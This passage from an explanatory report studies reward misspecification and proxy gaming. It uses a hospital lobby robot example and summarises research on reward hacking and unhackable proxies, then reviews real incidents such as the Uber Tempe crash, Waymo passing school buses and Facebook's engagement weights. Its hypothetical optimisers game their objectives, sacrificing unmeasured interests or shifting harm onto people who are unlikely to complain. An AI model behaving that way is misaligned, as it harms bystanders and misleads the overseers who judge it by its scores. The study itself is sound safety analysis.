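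The model assumes that the proxy ignores some attributes completely. Neth points out that a proxy can instead depend on every attribute but in too simple a way, for example by adding up attributes that deserve different weights. This is partly true of the lobby robot's count of users served. The count is one lower for each wheelchair user the robot fails to help, so the objective includes wheelchair access, though perhaps at much less than its real importance.

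We can calculate how much a crude count helps in the lobby. Suppose the proxy gives service and comfort their correct weight of 1, and access and staff time a smaller weight.

| Weight on access and staff time | Utility after full optimisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 19.0 |
| 1/5 | 16.6 |
| 1/10 | 15.5 |
| 0 | 14.1 |

Getting the weight wrong by half loses only 5% of the utility. At a tenth of the proper weight, the lobby ends slightly worse than it began, almost as if the two attributes had been left out of the objective.

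In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up Neth's point and study proxies that rise with every attribute but trade attributes off at the wrong rates. Assuming the set of possible states is bounded, they prove that optimising some such proxy brings utility to or below a given level if and only if some Pareto-optimal state has utility at or below that level. For any Pareto-optimal state, they construct a proxy that rises with every attribute and reaches its maximum only there.

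In the lobby, the worst Pareto-optimal state is one like (10, 0, 0, 0), which has perfect service, nothing else, and a utility of 10. A sufficiently lopsided proxy that counts all four attributes can therefore do more damage than one that ignores two of them. Cross and colleagues give the example of an automated restaurant manager that has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction. Its objective rises with both, but its score can still be highest when it serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely.

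The utility lost depends as much on the shape of the limit as on the error in the weights. With the curved limit in the lobby, an error in the weights loses little. But suppose a robot divides 10 units between a and b, and people value 2a + b while the proxy is a + 2b. The robot puts all 10 units into b and produces a utility of 10, when 20 was possible. The four lobby policies are closer to this second case, since a small change in the weight on discomfort around 1.25 switches the robot from Cautious to Brisk.

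Cross and colleagues show that harmful proxies exist, not that designers are likely to choose them. This limitation matters even more for their results on proxies that agree with people about nearly every state. In one example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. The proxy matches human values for three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so a search for the highest score selects the crash. But the error falls on the worst setting only because the proof places it there. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that one of their other constructions is not particularly natural, and that estimating how likely such proxies are would require assumptions about how training produces them. They favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random among the better actions.

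### Freezing the rest, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, and for both they assume that utility and the resource limit are smooth, with no increasing returns.

One remedy is to keep every unlisted attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the listed attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility, but there may be no gain available. From (1, 1, 7, 7), access and staff time together use 98 of the 100 units and service and comfort use the other 2, so the robot could make no gain. From (1, 1, 5, 5), it could raise service and comfort to reach (5, 5, 5, 5). The remedy also requires the robot to avoid changing things that nobody has listed, which is hard to arrange. Researchers have tried to approximate it by penalising the robot's overall impact.

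The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. To do this, the designers need to know each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra resource it uses. In the lobby, this is 1/(2 × the attribute's level). At the start, it is 0.5 for service and comfort but only about 0.07 for access and staff time, so the original objective listed the right two attributes for that moment. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should stop the robot. If it has already gone on to (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7), access and staff time are now more sensitive, so the designers should list those instead.

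Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement under several conditions. The robot must change the world slowly compared with the interval between updates, let people switch it off or change its objective, and be *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unlisted attribute only as far as the gain in a listed one requires. An inefficient robot could destroy a great deal of access for a tiny gain in service before anyone had time to react, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

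Combining the remedies can lead to the best possible state. The designers list only the most and the least sensitive attributes and freeze the others. In the lobby, they might start with service and access, which takes the robot from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7). If they then listed comfort and staff time, the robot would finish at (5, 5, 5, 5).

Neth objects that designers who can measure every attribute and its sensitivity hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests a more modest version, in which people stop the robot when things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. The lobby manager would then need to know only roughly whether things are getting better or worse, but even that may be hard to tell. Wheelchair users who find the lobby difficult may go to another hospital without complaining, and the receptionists may be short of time because of a flu outbreak.

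### Proxies that are safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask whether changing a policy to increase the proxy reward could ever decrease the true reward, rather than where full optimisation ends. They call a proxy *unhackable* if the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, though ties are allowed.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. Roughly, designers can leave things out as long as the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing they include. The lobby's objective would fail this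 test if privacy, wheelchair access and staff time together mattered more than comfort.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of policies that do not all behave identically, there is a useful unhackable proxy that does not reproduce the full ranking. For example, if the manager's true weight on a discomfort event is 2, the four lobby policies get the scores in the middle column. A proxy with a weight of 1.75 gives them the scores in the right column.

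| Policy | True score, w = 2 | Proxy score, w = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 16 | 16.5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 8.5 |
| Brisk | 4 | 8.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ties Moderate with Brisk but reverses no pair, so it is unhackable. At any weight below 1.75, it would put Brisk above Moderate, and the manager would disagree.

This safety disappears if the robot can also choose between policies at random. Suppose it follows Cautious in 40% of its hours and stays parked in the rest. This schedule has a true score of 6.4 and a proxy score of 6.6. The manager prefers it to Brisk, but Brisk has the higher proxy score.

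The same construction works in general. Brisk is worth as much to the manager as following Cautious 25% of the time and parking otherwise, but its proxy score equals that of following Cautious 52% of the time. For any share between 25% and 52%, the two rewards rank the resulting schedule and Brisk in opposite orders. This can be avoided only if the two shares are equal for every policy, in which case the rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that randomise each action separately. An unhackable proxy must rank those policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives them all the same value. This holds even if only policies that score well on the proxy are considered.

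Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a reversed pair even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. So a hackable proxy may never cause trouble, and they note that care has usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, reward hacking occurs if the policy that is best for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose Cautious is the reference policy in the lobby. A proxy with a weight of 1.75 does not lead to reward hacking, because Cautious is also the best policy for that proxy. With a weight of 1, the best policy for the proxy is Brisk, which lowers the true score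 from 16 to 4. This would count as reward hacking if the proxy had met the correlation requirement.

### Fixed objectives and very capable systems

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how these dangers grow with a system's abilities. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and that stay fixed once the system starts learning about its environment.

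Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two outcomes. Under this definition, the danger comes from competence, because an incompetent system cannot bring about extreme outcomes.

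Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain about what people want:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of maximising a random objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the random objective's result (with an allowance for its variability) is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

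That is not much data, but the minimum grows if acceptable outcomes are rarer or if any particular outcome is harder to bring about. Marklund and colleagues expect the minimum to be impractically large. For a system that maintains a large company's software, they estimate that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. Designers might need to specify millions or billions of them, because most would be unattainable. The theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the groups must still be independent.

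Another, more encouraging theorem of theirs shows that, however little information a proxy may contain, some proxy with a limited amount of optimisation will do better than an uninformed policy, as long as the best uninformed policies are not always equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It does not identify the right amount of optimisation. The paper also recommends updating the objective while the system works, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do.

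### What a robot with wheels and a speaker can trade away

The lobby robot can drive, talk and show things on a screen, so it cannot affect many of the interests its objective leaves out. It cannot make the entrance ramp steeper or slow down the lifts, however much it optimises. Step 2 of the proof fails for attributes such as ramp steepness and lift speed.

The proof applies to interests that the robot can sacrifice for a higher score. The robot can pass a difficult question to the receptionist and move on to the next visitor. It can speak a patient's destination aloud if that saves time, or wait in the space where wheelchairs turn if more people pass there. The hour with thirty quick visitors and five slow ones is a small example of Theorem 1, since maximising the number served left the slow visitors with no help.

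In that example, slow visitors can get no worse service than they would without a robot, provided that the receptionists can still help them. The hospital partly determines how bad that service can get. If it cut the reception staff because of the robot's excellent figures, slow visitors would be worse off than before the robot arrived.

The effect also depends on how much optimisation is done. If a manager chooses among four policies that people have watched, the robot cannot make the small, repeated trades in the proof. Privacy and access then depend on which policy is chosen, and someone can check them beforehand. A robot that learns by trying millions of variations comes closer to the proof's model, although training usually stops well before it reaches the true maximum.

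This robot can probably bring about a broad kind of outcome, such as a calm and productive hour, at least half the time. With p at 0.5 and D still at 2.3, the catastrophe theorem's minimum is very low, at less than 5 bits. Even a lobby robot that maximised a random objective could do little worse than block a doorway all day, so there is hardly any gap between the two kinds of ignorance. Incompetence is the more immediate danger here, since a robot that falls over next to a patient can cause harm.

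These conclusions depend on what the robot can control, which may change after the engineers write the objective. Suppose the hospital later lets the robot call the lifts so that it can escort visitors upstairs. Holding a lift for its next visitor would save the robot time, but a wheelchair user waiting on another floor would have no other way down.

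## Recorded harms from robots and automated vehicles

Theory predicts harm when a system can gain by giving up something its objective leaves out. To tell whether a real incident fits, we need to know what the designers optimised or tuned, who was harmed, and whether any evidence links the harm to that design choice. The link is usually the hardest to establish, because companies seldom publish their objectives and a crash may result as much from a distracted employee or a misread sensor as from a bad trade-off.

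### Braking rules in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

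| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other"; no predicted path crosses the car's |
| 1.5 | 44 | The software places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software predicts a bicycle directly in the car's path, too late to steer around it |
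| 0.2 | 41 | An alarm sounds, and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The employee takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they sometimes encountered people crossing mid-road.

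Uber's software treated an imminent collision as an emergency if avoiding it required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or with a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the car delayed braking for one second so that the software could check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and so that the employee could take over. No alarm sounded when this delay began. If the hazard remained, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, provided that this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually.

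Uber told investigators that it used the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Such manoeuvres are dangerous on a public road. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not link these collisions to false alarms. But a car travelling at 43 miles per hour covers about 19 metres during the delay.

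We used the recorded speeds to estimate roughly how much Uber's braking rules affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39. The difference is modest because, at the permitted jerk, the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking Uber allowed. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at 20 to 25 miles per hour.

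The rule against braking just to soften a collision treated all collisions as equally bad. Many of the rewards described earlier have the same fault because they subtract the same amount for a collision at any speed. Under such a reward, a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone gains nothing by slowing down.

However, Uber's engineers wrote these braking rules themselves, and they had to decide how much delay in a real emergency to accept in return for fewer false alarms. The crash is therefore closer to an example of a badly chosen weight. It is not an example of a learning system exploiting a loophole, because the car did not learn the rules by maximising a reward.

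### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB named the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road, not the braking rules, because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She was streaming a video and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

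The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of its operators and failure to guard against the complacency that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works as contributing causes. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

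The NTSB concluded that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risks of testing on public roads. It also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber and Volvo had considered Uber's system and Volvo's incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and nothing determined which commands the brakes would follow if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

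Uber had made another trade-off in autumn 2017, a few months before the crash. Its test cars used to carry two employees, one in the driver's seat and one who monitored the car's path and took notes on a laptop. The company gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars but left fewer people watching each one. It argued that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough. Nobody knows whether a second employee would have noticed the phone or the woman.

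After the crash, Uber restored the second employee, kept Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay. Its cars now braked in an emergency even if they could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also improved its software and lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 miles per hour to 25. It reported no increase in false alarms, which might mean that the delay had never been necessary, though the better software and lower speed could also explain the result.

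The evidence therefore links the braking rules to a higher risk of serious harm, but does not show that different rules would have saved the woman's life. The NTSB (2019) also focused mainly on supervision in its recommendations to regulators. It asked federal regulators to require and evaluate safety reports from companies that test such cars, and asked Arizona to require a plan for handling inattentive operators before issuing permits.

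### Waymo's more assertive cars

Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, were so cautious that they held up other people. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

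Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the road. Traffic rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. Human drivers would cross the line to get round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. A car that never crossed the line would obey one rule but hold up everyone behind it.

Some passengers liked the change. One had avoided taking Waymos into the centre of San Francisco because they got stuck, but now found them as agile as a human driver. People outside the cars had more mixed reactions. A man on a crosswalk told Bindley that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front, which caught him off guard. A police officer in nearby San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. These are anecdotes, and Waymo did not disclose which settings it had changed or how it measured the results, but they fit a familiar pattern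 in which a service improves for its users and gets somewhat worse for bystanders.

### Cars that drove past school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) when it opened an investigation that October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

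Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a conflict between two goals. The cars were meant to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, but also to stay stopped while a school bus had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. In some cases, a car that had stopped for a bus calculated that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on.

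The features for priority vehicles already existed, but according to Waymo, the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes wrongly classified the cars as being in the way. To remedy this, Waymo stopped the software from putting this concern above staying stopped for the bus. It is unclear from the recall report whether the original priority came from a weight, a written rule or training, but the report is unusually direct evidence that the way a system ranked its goals led to illegal behaviour.

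Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault but no collisions, so the fault endangered children without causing any known injuries. In a letter, the Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed its update had already made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. Five of Austin's 19 school bus violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Waymo did not finish installing the new software until 17 November, so some of those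 cars may not have had it yet. But the violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* put Austin's total at 24 by mid-January 2026.

One of the January violations differed in that it followed a human error. According to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause of this and similar incidents.

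On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) added that the total incident count is hidden from the public and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

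The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the recall query came almost a year later. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period and half of them came after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen by roughly four-fifths. Children would still be at risk from a fault that Waymo had declared fixed. Without the total number of incidents and their dates, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell how much the cars improved.

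### Did assertive driving cause the violations?

Waymo's recall report attributes the school bus fault to the new predictions and doesn't mention any effort to make the cars assertive. The two may still be connected, since Waymo wanted cars that obstructed other people less, and its cars then drove past school buses to avoid obstructing them. The release with the fault also reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, the same month as the illegal U-turn in San Bruno, but one software release can contain many changes, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

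In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), outside specialists in automated driving found Waymo's school bus violations concerning given the company's push for more assertive driving. The article warned that cars built to drive more like people might pick up dangerous human habits. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has made a finding that supports a link between the violations and that push.

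A rival explanation is that the software's architecture changed. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told The Verge that the incidents look like the result of such a change, though she was inferring it from the cars' behaviour. Older systems use separate modules to detect objects, classify them and apply explicit safety rules. Newer ones rely more on a single model that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, based on patterns in human driving. Waymo says it uses a mixture of both.

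The cars may also have trouble recognising the signals. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns. Changing the car's priorities would not fix a recognition problem. The January query to the remote assistant is consistent with such a problem, since the car would not have needed to send it if its software had identified the signals with confidence.

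Waymo's refusal to keep away from schools shows a trade-off more clearly than anything in the software. Cummings pointed out that the district was asking for a pause of about an hour and a half a day. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company was putting its operations ahead of safety by continuing to run while the violations went on. Waymo based its reply on its belief that the cars were already safer than human drivers. Even if that was true on average, a short pause could have protected the children with little disruption to the rest of the service.

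### A good crash record and a bad bus record

By Waymo's own comparisons, its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. The company told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Peña said in a statement on the recall that the cars' rate of injury crashes with pedestrians was one-twelfth the human rate.

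They are of little use for judging how cars behave around school buses, however, because a car that passes a bus illegally without hitting anyone does not appear in crash statistics. Deaths from such violations are very rare. The Verge cites an NHTSA figure of 61 from 2000 to 2023, or about two and a half a year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so human drivers would cause about 0.0001 such deaths per 100 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet ten times as dangerous around school buses would still have less than one chance in a thousand of killing anyone this way, so its crash record would probably not reveal the danger.

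In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers, which contradicts the company's claim to be better than them. The comparison is difficult because human violations often go unrecorded. Most of the known incidents happened in Austin, which may be because the city had recently fitted its school buses with cameras that film passing cars. Education Week (2026) reported nine incidents in Atlanta since May 2025.

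A defender of Waymo could use the same arithmetic. If deaths around school buses are so rare, even a tenfold increase would add almost nothing to the total, while a 91% reduction in serious crashes would prevent a great deal of suffering. A weighted sum of all injuries would strongly favor the cars. The school district, however, treated the law on school buses as a limit, so good results elsewhere could not offset violations. Koopman objected that Waymo may like the odds, but "it is not their gamble to make". Unlike the passengers, the children at the bus stop had not chosen to use the service.

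On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The incident apparently did not involve a bus. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, braking from 17 miles per hour to 6 before the impact. Nothing published so far connects the collision to assertive driving, though investigators could reasonably ask whether 17 miles per hour was too fast beside double-parked cars at drop-off time. The car braked even though it could not avoid the collision, something Uber's rules had prohibited in Tempe.

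### Delivery robots on the pavement

Pavement delivery robots are much slower and lighter than cars, so they are less likely to injure people seriously, but they can still block someone's way. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the dropped kerb she needed to leave the road. The traffic lights changed while she was still in the street. The university paused its trial of the robots after she complained publicly.

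A robot waiting on a dropped kerb can trap a wheelchair user in traffic, while most pedestrians can step around it with little trouble. Counting collisions or measuring distance would miss this harm, because it depends on where the robot waits. Ackerman's account is good evidence of who was at risk, but it cannot show whether Starship's engineers had left kerb access out of the robot's objective or had included it and made a mistake in the map or the software.

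Pittsburgh later ran a public pilot with a different company's robots, which Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) observed for *Sharing the Sidewalk*. They saw robots distract and obstruct people, including children and dog walkers, and heard concerns about access for disabled people. They also saw passers-by rescue stuck robots. This help is also a burden on the public, but a company that counts completed deliveries would record only the benefit.

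Such conflicts have continued as the robots have spread. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood, California, showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter. A video like this can show that a conflict happened, but not how often robots pass scooter users without trouble. To find out, a city would need to count encounters as well as complaints, and count them separately for people who cannot step off the kerb.

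### One hospital robot, two kinds of ward

In an older study closer to the lobby example, *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi observed and interviewed staff at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the postnatal wards fitted the robot into their work and social life, while those on the medical wards resented it.

The robot was the same in both places, so its design alone cannot explain the difference. Mutlu and Forlizzi attributed it to the patients and the work. Staff on the medical wards had little tolerance for interruptions, and their corridors were busy and cluttered, so the robot often got stuck. Many also felt they got too little in return for the disruption. An ethnographic study of a single hospital is well suited to finding such reasons, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

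A count of successful deliveries would have missed most of these problems. A single discomfort weight for the whole hospital would have missed most of them too, because the same interruption was more disruptive on a medical ward than on a postnatal one. Ordinary deliveries were enough to cause trouble on wards where the staff had no time to spare for a robot, and the study does not suggest that anyone had optimised the robot against the nurses' interests.

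### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Some of those affected by a robot cannot complain. A robotic lawnmower is meant to keep the grass short without anyone having to push it. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a robotic lawnmower meets a hedgehog by running 18 models into hedgehogs that were already dead.

Every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young hedgehogs that weighed less than 200 grams and still depended on their mothers. The damage ranged from none to injuries that would have killed a live animal. The experiment provides direct evidence of how a mower can injure a hedgehog, but not of how often this happens, since a live hedgehog might run away or might curl up and stay where it is.

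Field reports suggest that serious cut injuries to hedgehogs are not rare. Anne Berger (2024) collected 370 cases in Germany over about 16 months, and nearly half of the animals died. The people who reported the cases had found the hedgehogs by chance and usually could not identify the machine responsible. Some of the injuries may have come from grass trimmers or other garden tools.

The differences between the mowers suggest that owners can keep a tidy lawn without killing hedgehogs. Rasmussen and colleagues found less damage from models with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive. Owners can also prevent many encounters by running the mower only in daylight, because hedgehogs are mostly active at night. Cologne and some other German cities have banned the use of robotic mowers after dark.

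## Recorded harms from software that optimised the wrong measure

In the robot cases, investigators could usually establish who was hurt, but seldom what the designers had set the machine to maximise. Researchers can sometimes find this out for software, because its formulas and decisions often remain in files and logs. They can then recalculate the decisions with a different measure and see whether the harm shrinks.

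Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. Outsiders can document unequal results, but they can only guess at the cause without the training data, the objective and the prediction method. Access to this material is still uncommon, but Obermeyer and colleagues had enough of it to test the cause directly. Journalists pieced together Facebook's ranking formula from internal documents, while OpenAI and Google described their own mistakes.

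### Health costs in place of health need

Health systems in the United States offer extra care to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so many systems use commercial software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care instead.

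Cost is a flawed proxy for illness because it depends on how much treatment people can get as well as how much they need. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores for the same level of illness. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

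The algorithm did not use race as an input. It also predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025). A check of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was the choice to predict costs.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for automatic enrolment. To estimate the share without the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients rose to 46.5%.

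They also trained new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target must therefore explain the difference. (The 14.1% figure differs from 17.7% because it comes from the researchers' own model, which they tested on a subset of the patients.)

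The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions, which cut the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes as a limitation that the original study covered a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check shows that the fault extended beyond that hospital, but it does not show how common the fault is in competing products.

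In the 2025 study, 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough for a method of detecting biased targets to identify the least biased one. Giving the algorithm more information about each patient can worsen its risk scores. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), which revisits the health-cost case, recommends leaving out an input if it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions when the other inputs are held fixed. For example, living near a good clinic might raise spending on a patient while keeping that patient healthier.

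The lobby robot could easily have the same fault. Suppose the engineers measure discomfort by counting complaints, and the robot can take either of two routes, each of which upsets 10 people an hour. On the first route, 8 of them complain. On the second, where many people speak little of the hospital's main language, 4 complain. The second route appears to cause half as much discomfort, so training will favour it. The health algorithm only ranked patients and could not change their health or the cost of their care, whereas the robot would move its intrusions to the people least likely to report them.

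### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would prioritise posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen people's relationships and improve their well-being.

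Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in internal documents that the company had a second motive, the fear that people might eventually stop using the site. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017.

To measure "meaningful" interaction, Facebook gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

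These weights mattered because a comment can express affection or contempt. In autumn 2018, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment was classed as significant, together they counted for as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in changing the formula, but Facebook's own data scientists took the complaint seriously and concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material amplified angry voices.

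Publishers and politicians also adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain reported that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties may have preferred to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning, but they told Facebook this in private, and BuzzFeed described similar pressure.

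The new ranking achieved part of what Facebook wanted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt the quality of their feeds had declined.

### Three years of changing one weight

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal documents to trace how Facebook revised the value of emoji reactions.

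| Period | Value of "angry", in likes | Value of "love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
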